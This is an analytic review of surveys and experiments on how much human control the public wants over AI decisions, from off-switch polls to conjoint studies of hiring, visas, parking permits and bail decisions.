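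Other pollsters have asked about worry rather than expectation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 69% of 1,509 adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans, and 41% were very or extremely concerned. People can worry about something they consider unlikely if it would be bad enough, so these figures probably overstate how many expect humans to lose control.

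People also don't have much faith in the institutions that would have to keep control. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 2026). In a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, two-thirds believed the federal government would not enact policies to ensure appropriate use of AI, according to Elektrine's *CBS News poll finds most doubt government will ensure AI used appropriately* (2026). "Appropriate use" covers more than human control. Still, if 8 in 10 want the government to keep AI under control and two-thirds doubt its policies, close to half of adults must hold both views, unless opinion changed a lot between May and October. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, may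 be one of them. He brought up the *Terminator* films and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

People feel differently about the technology they already have. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 79% of 1,002 registered voters felt they controlled technology, while 20% felt it controlled them. The split was the same almost 30 years ago. These answers concern people's control over their own devices, and the question was not specifically about AI.

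These polls suggest that whether people assume humans stay in control depends heavily on which AI they have in mind. At most 39% of the voters Bryson Gillette polled could have been picturing humans firmly in control of superintelligence. But a person who hears "AI" and thinks of a chatbot on her phone may never doubt that she is in charge of it. Optimism about AI in general could therefore rest on an assumption of control that most people would drop if asked about much more capable systems.

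### Do optimists expect control?

If optimism about AI depends on expecting humans to stay in control, optimists should be more likely than pessimists to expect it. Pollsters can test this by asking the same people about both and comparing the two groups, but they rarely publish that comparison. For example, AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) breaks answers down by sex, party, race, education, past vote and age, but not by whether people are excited or concerned about AI.

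The totals do limit how many optimists could have rejected an off switch. In the institute's survey, 18% of voters were more excited than concerned about AI, and only 6% rejected an off switch. Even if everyone who rejected it was excited, at least two-thirds of the excited voters did not reject it. Among voters aged 18 to 34, however, 26% were excited and 74% wanted an off switch, so every excited young voter could be among the 26% who didn't agree. That is unlikely, but only a breakdown of the answers could rule it out.

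In Bryson Gillette's 2025 results, 67% of respondents said that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to. At least 33% must have given both answers, which is about half of those who found the scientific benefits persuasive. Many people who see the appeal of superhuman AI therefore count a loss of control against it. This is evidence about what they want, but they may still expect humans to lose control.

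The AIMS survey is the most informative on expectations. Bullock and colleagues combined the question about creators' control into an index with two others, on trust in AI companies and on whether the creators of large language models put safety before profit. People who scored higher on this index also tended to trust AI technologies more (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match) and to see less risk in AI (−0.39). Both results are what we would expect if the claim were true.

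The index measures much more than control, and some people are more trusting than others in general. Trust in government correlated with trust in AI technologies almost as strongly as the index did (0.62), and it is hard to see why confidence in government would reflect a belief that companies can control their models. The AIMS data are public, so another researcher could calculate the correlation for the control question alone. Even a strong correlation would not show whether expecting control makes people like AI or the reverse.

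In Bryson Gillette's 2026 poll, 58% of voters opposed building superintelligent AI, and 61% said that humans would keep little or no control. These could be almost entirely the same people, as we would expect if public optimism about AI assumes that humans stay in control. But the totals could also be the same if most of the people who expected little or no human control did not oppose building superintelligent AI.

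Feeling in control of one's own devices does not seem to produce optimism about AI. Fox News found that women were slightly more likely than men to feel in control of technology, as were voters aged 65 and over compared with those under 30. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's survey from the same week, 65% of women were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 47% of men, as were 73% of the oldest voters, compared with 41% of those under 35. This does little to weaken the claim that optimism about AI assumes human control, since people can feel in control of their phones and still doubt that anyone can control a company like OpenAI.

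### Would people agree to anything?

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. This *agreement bias* could inflate the 86% support for an off switch, especially as voters were given no reason to object and an off switch has no obvious drawback. The institute included opposing arguments in its questions on specific policies, and support was lower. When it asked whether the US should work with other countries on AI safety standards, it listed loss of human control among the supporters' reasons and slower American progress among the opponents'. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed. Part of the difference must come from the policy itself, because some people who want an off switch don't want foreign governments involved.

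The AIMS survey gives a rough idea of the size of agreement bias. It included the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same statement with "oppose" instead of "support", each rated from 1 to 7. Consistent answers would produce averages that add up to 8, but the averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30. Agreement bias may therefore have raised each average by about 0.15 points, which is small. The bias could be larger when people can only agree, disagree or say they're not sure, as in the AI Policy Institute's survey, but it seems very unlikely to turn a minority into 86%. The 78% who chose guardrails over no regulation weren't asked to agree with a statement, and the guardrails explicitly covered AI evading human control.

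A more serious weakness is that the questions do not define control. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that it did not specify how an off switch would work. It could mean cutting a data centre's power, withdrawing customers' access to a model, or restricting the chips that run it. The question also left out who would hold the switch. A voter may have imagined the company, the president or an international body, and might well object to the other two, so the majority for human control would probably shrink if the question named who would have it. When the institute asked who should set and check safety standards, 62% preferred the federal government and 24% preferred the companies. When the Future of Life Institute's survey asked who should decide how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations narrowly came first. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's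 handling of AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

### How much people care

People can sincerely want human control without caring much about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), in The Argument magazine, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and still left AI out of their top two. The remaining 2% or so who thought extinction was likely did rank AI in their top two, and they make up roughly 7% of those who held that belief. Apparently, the belief makes voters hardly any more likely to treat AI as a leading issue.

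People also rarely mention loss of control when they describe AI in their own words. Fox News asked voters how they felt about AI and grouped the answers. About 10% said they were afraid or called it dangerous, 5% mentioned jobs and 1% mentioned science fiction, but no group was specifically about losing control. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults, whose most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and the erosion of truth.

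When pollsters present loss of control alongside one other worry, it tends to rank second. It ranked below economic disruption in the pollster Kristen Soltis Anderson's research, and below people using AI for harm in Quinnipiac University's September poll. If people care more about jobs than control, promises about jobs might win over more doubters than promises that humans can switch AI off.

There are reasonable replies to this. A ranking of national issues shows only what people find most urgent. In Echelon Insights' June survey, 46% put the cost of living in their top two, while 4% put AI there and 6% the environment and climate change. Someone who complains about "lack of regulation" may also be asking for human control in other words. Anderson, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that economic change and the question of who is in charge "go hand in hand" for workers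 and business leaders. Workers want a say in what they produce and a share of the benefits, and 86% of the business owners and executives in her research said that full ownership and control of the AI they use should be a priority. But this link holds only for some kinds of control. A company that owns its AI systems outright could use them to replace its staff, leaving its workers with less control than before.

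Jain's own explanation is that the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see it in their lives. He compares it to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationally, was unpopular, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. People may likewise care much more about control of AI after losing some of it. But many voters had long-standing views on abortion, while Jain's colleague Jerusalem Demsas points out that Americans are still forming their opinions of AI. Current polls may therefore predict their reaction even less well than the abortion polls did.

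## Comparing support at different levels of autonomy

People who say they want AI under control could mean anything from an emergency off switch to a person making every decision. Researchers can narrow this down by describing several ways to make the same decision and asking which is best. The Swiss study *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* did this with 1,514 people in early 2022 and a separate sample of 1,488 in summer 2023, after ChatGPT launched. Respondents chose one of four arrangements for each of seven decisions, from identifying fake news to releasing prisoners.

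| Who decides | What the option involved | Chose it in 2022 | Chose it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | AI plays no part | 18% | 26% |
| A person with AI advice | AI suggests the best decision and a person makes it | 42% | 41% |
| AI with a human check | AI makes the decision, and a person always checks it and steps in if necessary | 30% | 26% |
| AI alone | AI decides independently and automatically | 8% | 7% |

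In 2023, an average of two-thirds of answers across the seven decisions favoured one of the two arrangements that involve both a person and AI.

The shares also give a rough idea of how support falls as autonomy rises, if we assume that people who chose one arrangement would accept any that gives AI less authority but none that gives it more. On that assumption, 73% would have let AI advise in 2023, 33% would have let it decide with a human check, and 7% would have let it decide alone. Support drops by about 40 percentage points when AI goes from advising to deciding, and by another 26 points when the human check is removed. But removing the check loses a larger proportion of the remaining support, four-fifths of the people who would let AI decide at all.

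The 41-point drop is hard to explain if all reluctance about AI comes from fear of losing control, because humans still have control when a person checks every decision and can overturn it. Yet 41% of answers favoured a stronger requirement, that AI advise and a person decide. Some of these respondents may have doubted that the checks would be real. Others may have thought that a person ought to make such decisions.

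The Swiss option is also stricter than human-on-the-loop oversight, which doesn't require a person to examine each decision. Fewer people would probably have supported an arrangement in which someone only monitors a dashboard.

It is unclear whether support usually falls gradually or drops sharply at a particular point. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for a vignette experiment in Romania, treats this as an open question. The experiment will describe facial reconstructive surgery at four levels of AI involvement. The researchers expect the largest drop in support when AI plans the operation autonomously and leaves the surgeon only a small role in correcting it. They have not yet reported results.

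### How support varies with the decision

Swiss support varies widely between decisions, which the averages don't show. Only about 3% of respondents in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* would accept AI deciding without human oversight whether to stop a patient's therapy. In 2023, about 40% wanted humans alone to make high-stakes decisions such as stopping therapy, releasing a prisoner or choosing job applicants to interview. The paper also lists medical diagnosis among these decisions, but the share wanting only humans to make diagnoses was probably lower, since it was 31% even among people with the least education.

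People were more comfortable with AI involvement in financial decisions. On a scale from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (a person alone), the average preference for setting insurance premiums was 2.58 in 2023, about midway between an AI decision with a human check and a human decision with AI advice. For loans it was 2.81. Both averages had risen by about a quarter of a point since 2022, so people wanted more human involvement than before even in these less sensitive cases.

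Support for human-only decisions rose from 18% to 26%, but the increase was uneven. The share who wanted humans alone to decide whether to stop therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers and from 28% to 32% among German speakers. The researchers suggest that different media coverage may explain part of the gap between the language regions. They can't show that ChatGPT or the publicity around it caused the overall change, because they only compared two points in time. It is also hard to attribute the change to fears of superhuman machines, because the researchers asked respondents to think of existing AI and its obvious further developments, not of films such as *Terminator*.

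Americans seem even more reluctant to give AI authority. In July 2026, Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults for the National AI Opinion Monitor about using AI in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. In each case, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. More would accept AI as an assistant, but still only a minority (34% for hiring and 26% for parole). Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involvement.

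For these decisions, about as many people in the United States want humans alone to decide as chose all the other answers combined, so the wish for a compromise between human and machine is not nearly universal. The contrast with Switzerland may reflect differences between the countries, the three years between the surveys, or the fact that all five American decisions could change someone's life. The American sample came from an opt-in panel with quotas, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large gap between support for assistance and support for unsupervised authority.

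*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets et al., 2024) reports three studies on government decisions in the UK. Respondents wanted AI to advise politicians, citizens and human experts instead of deciding by itself, and to have considerably less weight than any of them. They didn't want to exclude it, and they found it more suitable for decisions that were not ideologically charged. In a more recent Ipsos poll, described in Computing's *Britons fear AI could erode 'human touch' in public services, poll suggests*, most Britons feared AI could erode human contact and oversight, while one in three thought it could reduce administrative work.

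### What people prefer and what they accept

A person may think a human should check loan decisions and still tolerate a bank that automates them. Surveys that ask which arrangement is best therefore tend to understate how much AI autonomy people would accept.

The Swiss researchers also asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision, without specifying whether a person could overrule the system. In 2023, 32% of answers were favourable, compared with the 7% that named AI alone as the best arrangement. Even if everyone who preferred AI alone answered favourably, at least three-quarters of the favourable answers must have come from people who thought a person should be involved.

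That result fits the claim that optimism assumes human control. The 32% is also very close to the 33% who thought AI should decide either alone or with a human check, as we would expect if people who accepted an AI decision were mostly picturing someone checking it. But the totals could match by coincidence. Some respondents may also have pictured AI acting alone and found that tolerable, but preferred a human check when the next question offered one.

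Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) measured acceptance more directly in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*. In October 2022 they ran a conjoint experiment with 1,008 US adults, who rated hypothetical AI systems one at a time. The systems drove cars, flew armed drones, performed surgery, helped the police with surveillance or moderated social media. The researchers randomly varied each system's precision, who regulated it, and whether it was fully autonomous, under human control, or able to switch between the two.

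Full autonomy reduced support by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, compared with human control. The effect is statistically clear but small, about a third the size of the effect of raising precision from 85% to 99%. The estimates imply that even a fully autonomous car with the lowest precision would score about 3.1, just above the neutral midpoint.

Kreps and colleagues conclude that people are more willing to use AI when humans and machines share control than under full autonomy or full human control. Their estimates support only the comparison with full autonomy. Systems that could switch between human and machine control scored 0.15 points higher than fully autonomous ones, but only 0.02 points higher than systems under human control, a difference well within sampling error. The human-control version was also a little odd because it described people in control without any help from the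 machine, then asked respondents whether they supported using AI in that setting.

The small effect of autonomy here is compatible with the overwhelming preference for human involvement in the Rutgers survey. Americans in the experiment could give an autonomous system a middling score without wanting it. They also had several other features to consider, including a stated level of precision, which may have reassured some of them. The experiment is the better guide to whether the public would tolerate autonomous AI, but the Rutgers survey is more useful for learning what people would choose.

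The effect also depends on what the AI is used for. In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues told some respondents that AI would enhance human judgement and others that AI would replace it. For moderating social media, support was about 9% higher when AI enhanced human judgement. For armed drones, support was higher when AI replaced human judgement. The researchers suggest that respondents may not know how drones work, or may be more open to autonomous weapons than most scholars believe.

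None of these comparisons tests what people assume when nobody mentions control, but an experiment on nursing care comes closer. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, people trusted AI-assisted care plans significantly more when they were told that humans kept control of the decisions than when they weren't told this. Some people therefore either didn't assume human control or found the explicit promise more reassuring than their own assumption. Estimating how many people assume human control by default would require a third version of the experiment.

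### What people hand over to AI agents

Hiring and parole are decisions that institutions make about people. AI agents instead carry out multi-step tasks for a user, so the question is how much of their own lives people want to hand over to AI.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. They imagined an AI system that could do the task completely and said how much of it they would want the system to do. Again, most of the 2,601 answers fell between the extremes: 15% were "the entire amount", 26% "a lot", 26% "a moderate amount", 18% "a little" and 16% "none".

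People were most willing to hand over communication tasks, where 25% wanted AI to do everything, and travel tasks, where 21% did. That share was about 10% for both physical and mental health, and 32% wanted no AI at all for mental health and emotional support. Personal finance divided people more evenly, with 17% wanting AI to do everything and 19% wanting it to do nothing.

The sample probably makes Americans look keener than they are, since 62% of respondents had a positive attitude to AI and more than half used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at least daily. The tasks also matter, because the survey defined an agent as a program that acts "to achieve user-defined goals". Someone who lets such an agent book an entire trip has still decided where to go, and can presumably stop using it if the bookings are bad.

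Respondents who wanted at least some AI involvement described how they would like the system to do the task. In 48% of the 2,156 usable answers, they asked it to act or to produce the finished work. The share was 77% for scheduling appointments, but one person wanted the agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted a system to act autonomously but leave major changes for the user to review. Wheeler and colleagues call this *bounded autonomy*, in which AI does much of the work and the user makes the final decisions on what matters.

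However, people explicitly kept the right to review, approve, override or make the final decision in only 8.8% of the answers, which is weak evidence for a general preference. But the question was about how AI should perform the task, so people had little reason to describe their own role. Some may have assumed that they could reject the result, though the low figure could equally mean that they didn't care.

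The ratings give better evidence that people distinguish between how much work AI does and how much authority it has. Average trust was 3.43 out of 5 for a team of a human and an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.02 for an AI agent alone. When respondents imagined such a team, their average rating for how far AI should take the lead was 2.65 out of 5. After adjustment for trust and other factors, people who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want AI to do any less of it, so a person can want an agent to do nearly everything and still want to stay involved.

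The same holds at work, according to a study of 844 tasks in 104 professions by Shao and colleagues, as described by Wheeler and colleagues. Workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human agency than experts thought technically necessary.

### Why many people reject both extremes

One reason to involve both people and AI is that each may catch the other's mistakes. In its March 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University asked Americans to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% preferred to rely on both AI and a human, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributed this to a lack of trust in AI. Distrust surely plays a part, but a patient who trusts the software might still reasonably want a doctor to check for anything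 it missed.

The question made the combination easy to choose because it didn't mention any extra cost or delay, and it concerned sources of information, not authority. Of two people in the 81%, one might want the doctor to have the last word when the doctor and the software disagree, while the other might go with whichever has the better record.

People also know that human decision-makers have faults. *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, a University of Exeter study of how people judge the risk of discrimination in public-sector hiring, found that people who had first thought about the limitations of human decisions viewed AI more favourably. This helps explain why someone who would never let an algorithm choose a new employee might still want it to go through the applications. A survey that starts by mentioning biased recruiters will therefore probably find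 more support for AI than one that starts by mentioning biased software.

Objections to AI deciding alone are often more about who should decide than who would decide best. Haesevoets and colleagues found that British respondents thought AI contributed less to the legitimacy of public decisions than politicians, citizens or experts did. Respondents thought AI's contribution came mainly from good results, and less from giving citizens a voice or making the process fair. Someone with this view could welcome AI's advice on which bridges need repair but object to it choosing whether to fund bridges or schools, however good its forecasts were.

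Part of the preference for the middle option may be an artefact of the surveys. Respondents with no firm opinion can choose a combination of human and AI without taking a strong position. The wording matters too, because "a combination" sounds like getting the benefits of both. But even with an easy middle option available, about half of the Americans in the Rutgers survey rejected any AI role in hiring, parole and similar decisions.

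### Why using AI doesn't mean wanting it in charge

In the Rutgers survey, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. For each of the five decisions, fewer than 10% of adults would let AI make the final call, so at least 62% of adults, or 86% of users, had used AI but would not give it that authority. Similarly, at least 17% of adults had used an AI tool but wanted AI to play no part in a given decision.

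This is consistent, since a user can close a chatbot but an applicant can't ignore an algorithm that rejects her. Quinnipiac found that 80% of Americans would be unwilling to have an AI program as a direct supervisor that assigned their tasks and schedules, while 15% would be willing. Yet scheduling was among the tasks that respondents in the study of AI agents most readily asked AI to do. The agent would serve the user's own goals, whereas an AI supervisor would direct people to work toward someone else's.

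Nearly a third of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires them to use AI, and 48% of daily users said they were worried about it, almost the same share as among all adults. In Kreps and colleagues' conjoint experiment, support for AI systems was about 5 points higher than trust in them on a 100-point scale, whatever the level of autonomy. People may support a technology they don't quite trust because they expect its benefits to outweigh its risks, or because they don't want to miss out.

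Experience with AI seems to make people somewhat more willing to let it act. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) analysed surveys of 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Respondents familiar with AI were more likely to support autonomous vehicles, surgery and cyber defence, but not autonomous weapons. People who already used ride-sharing apps were also more positive about autonomous vehicles, perhaps because they were used to letting someone else drive. But people were less supportive of AI automating tasks they were used to doing themselves. This may be why using a chatbot does little to prepare people for autonomous AI, since those who write with its help are still doing the writing and get no practice in handing it over.

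More recent evidence also suggests that experience has a modest effect. Among the respondents of Wheeler and colleagues, those who had used AI for a particular task wanted to automate more of it, but only by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4, after accounting for trust and other factors. They may also have wanted this before they used AI. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, most heavy users (63%) still thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who had not used it in the past month.

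## Weighing human control against accuracy and cost

Most people who tell pollsters they want a human involved don't have to give anything up in return. In practice, human control can make a service slower, more expensive or less accurate. Researchers can learn more about how much people value human control by making them choose, for example, between a system with more of it and one that makes fewer mistakes.

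It also matters why people want control. Some may want it because AI makes mistakes and someone has to catch them. Their wish for control should fade as AI becomes more reliable, and their optimism could survive a handover of authority to systems that had proved reliable. Others may think a person ought to make certain decisions even if the AI never made a mistake, so more reliable AI would not make up for losing control.

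### How a conjoint experiment measures what people value

Conjoint experiments force such choices, usually by showing people two options side by side in a table. Researchers measure a feature's importance by its *average marginal component effect*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as the change in the probability that people choose an option when only that feature changes, averaged over all combinations of the other features. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) makes explicit that the effect is also averaged over the people making the choices.

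*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) describes an experiment in which about half of the hiring systems let rejected applicants appeal to a person. The systems' features were assigned at random, so systems with an appeal had, on average, the same error rates and other features as systems without one. Job seekers chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without, so the effect of an appeal was 15.6 percentage points.

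A positive effect does not mean that most people want the feature. Suppose hiring systems differ only in whether a person is involved and whether errors are rare or common, and each version of each feature appears half the time. Three in five people look at errors first and prefer AI alone only as a tie-breaker. When a person is involved, their chance of choosing a system falls from 62.5% to 37.5%, an effect of −0.25. The other two in five insist on a person and use errors as the tie-breaker. For them the effect is +0.50. The average effect is

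0.6 × (−0.25) + 0.4 × 0.50 = +0.05

This is positive, even though 60% of people would choose AI alone if the systems were otherwise identical, because the minority's preferences are strong enough to outweigh the majority's.

The effects also don't show how many errors people would accept in return for a person's involvement. Suppose half of the people look only at whether a person is involved, and the other half look only at errors. Both features then have an effect of 0.25, even though the first half would accept any number of errors if a person were involved and the second half would accept none.

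### What job seekers chose

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 US job seekers through the opt-in platform Prolific in 2026. Three-quarters said that AI had evaluated them before. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems, answering the question of which one they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied in six features:

| Feature | Change | Effect on the chance of choosing the system |
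|---|---|---|
| Who decides | From AI alone to AI suggesting and a person deciding | +0.287 |
| Who decides | From AI alone to AI screening applicants first and a person deciding among those who pass | +0.257 |
| Errors | From wrongly rejecting 30% of qualified applicants to 10% | +0.285 |
| Appeal | A person reviews a rejection | +0.156 |
| Opt-out | Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +0.129 |
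| Explanation | The system gives a meaningful explanation | +0.128 |
| Bias audit | An independent body checks the system for bias | +0.068 |

Taken together, the two arrangements that included a person raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.272. Reducing wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% had almost the same effect, and the small difference could be due to chance.

This does not necessarily mean that job seekers would split evenly between an AI system that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants and a human decision-maker who wrongly rejects 30%. Some of them faced almost exactly this choice in the experiment, where it should have appeared in roughly 750 of the 15,352 pairs. The data are public, so another researcher could count which option people chose.

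Most respondents seem to share the average preference for systems with a person. About three-quarters chose those systems at a higher rate than systems without one. Each respondent made only eight choices, which is too few to measure an individual's preference well, but the differences between people were only slightly larger than chance would produce if everyone had the same preference.

Still, job seekers did not always insist on human involvement. Judging from the published averages, they chose AI-alone systems in about 23% of comparisons with systems that involved a person. That is well above the share of Americans in the Rutgers survey who would let AI make the final hiring decision, probably because the system involving a person was sometimes worse in other ways. Job seekers also had to choose a system even if they disliked both. On average, they rated an employer's right to use AI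 in hiring at 2.85 out of 5, below the midpoint.

The features in the table give control to different people. The employer's staff have control when a person makes the decision, while an appeal or an opt-out gives some of it to the applicant. Job seekers valued both kinds of control more than an audit, which may improve the system but doesn't help a rejected applicant get her case reconsidered.

### What happens when AI makes more mistakes

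If people value an appeal only as insurance against mistakes, they should value it more when the AI makes more of them. If appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections, they would rescue 5 out of every 100 qualified applicants when the AI wrongly rejects 10% of them, and 15 when it wrongly rejects 30%. These people should therefore value an appeal about three times as much in the second case.

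Wang and colleagues found no such increase. An appeal raised the chance of choosing a system by 15 percentage points when the error rate was 10%, and they estimated that this effect was only 0.1 points larger when the error rate was 30%.

An ordinary statistical test that finds no change is weak evidence that nothing changed, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a change. Wang and colleagues therefore used an *equivalence test*. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of up to 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. They then checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval, the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data, fell between −0.05 and +0.05. For appeals, it ran from −0.020 to +0.022, which ruled out any change large enough to matter by their standard. Opt-outs and bias audits also passed the test.

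If anything, people valued human involvement less when mistakes were most common, the opposite of what we would expect if they saw it as insurance against mistakes. Its effect was 0.285 when the error rate was 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that human involvement loses value as errors increase, because the decline was not statistically significant in an alternative model.

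The error rate may also mean something different when a person makes the decision. If a system with a human decision-maker wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, a respondent could reasonably assume that the 30% are the mistakes left after the person has caught what she can. Respondents who read the rate this way and still prefer her to an equally accurate AI must have some reason other than her ability to catch mistakes, or must not believe the stated rate.

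Comparing the two arrangements that involve a human also counts against the insurance explanation. When AI screens applicants first, the person never sees those it rejects and so can't correct wrongful rejections. Yet this arrangement had about nine-tenths of the effect of the one in which AI only makes suggestions, and the small gap between them did not grow as errors became more common.

However, people who choose between two columns in a table may simply count the advantages, giving a system the same credit for an appeal whatever its error rate. The effect of appeals would then be constant even if people wanted them purely as insurance. Wang and colleagues suggest that job seekers may instead doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer mistakes than its stated error rate implies. The results therefore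 rule out a simple form of the insurance explanation, in which people weigh each safeguard by how many mistakes it would correct, but they don't show what people valued instead.

### When accuracy and cost matter more

Respondents in a British experiment gave human involvement much less weight. For *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), Horvath, James and colleagues asked 2,143 people in an online panel in December 2019 to choose between systems for processing permit applications. Everyone considered work visas. Half then considered parking permits that officials had little discretion to refuse, and the other half considered permits based on need and caring responsibilities, over which officials had a lot of discretion.

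Increasing human involvement from nothing to 75% of the decision raised the chance of choosing a visa system by 0.04. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% increased it by 0.18, and raising the cost of an application from £10 to £1,000 lowered it by 0.20. Results for parking permits with little discretion were similar, except that cost mattered more. Raising the price from £10 to £100 lowered the chance by 0.18, compared with 0.08 for visas.

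When officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, 75% human involvement had no clear effect (0.01), and people seemed to like 25% best (0.04). The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* attributes this to concern about human bias. That is plausible, because an official who can decide who is needy enough can also play favourites. But the evidence that people prefer 25% is weak, because the estimate was significant only by a lenient standard.

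Laszlo Horvath, the lead researcher, concluded that citizens "want working technology" and will give up heavy human supervision to get it. The experiment doesn't quite establish this. Cost had a large effect partly because the highest price was a hundred times the lowest, and a narrower range would probably have produced a smaller effect. The clearest sign of a direct trade-off between cost and human involvement suggested the opposite of his conclusion. For parking permits with little discretion, a price of £100 put people off less when human involvement was high. This result could be due to chance, because Horvath and colleagues tested more than 60 such combinations.

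Human involvement mattered more to some people than to others. For visas, people who generally preferred personal contact to smartphone apps chose 47% of the systems without human involvement and 54% of those with the most. People who preferred apps showed no such pattern at the higher levels of involvement.

### Humans against algorithms

In mid-2022, Bansak and Paulson surveyed about 9,000 US adults for *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (2024), which covered decisions to release defendants before trial or to approve bank loans. In one part of the experiment, each person compared ten pairs of decision-makers, each with one human and one algorithm. For each pair, a table showed how many released defendants committed crimes, or how many borrowers defaulted, and how often each decision-maker wrongly jailed or refused white and minority people. These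 figures came from the same random distributions for humans and algorithms, so neither performed better on average.

People chose the human more often than the algorithm, by 7.6 percentage points for release decisions and 4.3 points for loans. But a crime rate 8 points lower than the human's would have offset this preference, giving the algorithm an even chance of being chosen.

The 8-point advantage the algorithm needed might have been much larger or smaller if the experiment had used a different range of crime rates. Crime rates ran from 10% to 50%, while loan default rates ran from 0% to 10%. Each extra point of defaults had about four times the effect of an extra point of crime, so moving from the worst rate to the best had nearly the same effect in both cases, about 0.43 for loans and 0.44 for crime. This suggests that people judged a rate largely by where it fell in the range they saw.

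The average also combines groups with opposite preferences. About a third of those who evaluated release decisions believed that algorithms are both fairer and better at limiting crime in the real world, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. Another 40% or so believed the same of human judges, and they chose the human 63% of the time. This suggests that people value human control as protection against bad decisions, since those who preferred human judges were the ones who trusted them to decide better. But Bansak and Paulson asked about these beliefs after people had made their choices, so some may have been justifying those choices.

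The experiment also shows why researchers should be careful with direct questions about values. When asked to rank their priorities, 26% of people put equal error rates for white and minority defendants first, and 20% put low error rates first. In their choices, however, people gave eliminating a 20-point racial gap in wrongful detention only as much weight as reducing both groups' rates by 3 points. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, likewise found that support for algorithms that treat groups more equally fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew. People who tell pollsters that human control is very important might also abandon it when keeping it means giving up something else. The job seekers mostly did not, which makes their preference more convincing than agreement with a statement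 about an off switch.

### Why the results differ

Higher stakes can't easily explain why the job seekers cared so much about human involvement. A judge who wrongly jails someone does more harm than an employer who wrongly turns down an application, yet the preference for a human was much weaker in the release decisions. Job seekers chose a hiring system that involved a person over one that did not roughly 77% of the time, while Bansak and Paulson's respondents chose the human judge about 54% of the time.

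The respondent's role may matter more. Job seekers imagined a system judging them, while most people who consider bail or visas imagine it judging someone else. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people subject to a decision reacted differently from observers. But the British experiment offers little support for this explanation. Many of its respondents could need a parking permit, yet human involvement mattered no more to them for permits than for visas.

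The design of the experiments seems the most likely explanation, as a comparison of the hiring and permit results suggests:

| Change | Hiring (Wang and colleagues) | Visas (Horvath and colleagues) | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point fewer errors | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| An appeal | 0.156 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Human involvement | 0.272 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

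Appeals and fewer errors mattered somewhat more to the job seekers than they did for visas, but human involvement mattered about seven times as much. If job seekers cared more about everything, the other two effects should have been much larger too. Having fewer features to consider can't explain the difference either, because both experiments had six.

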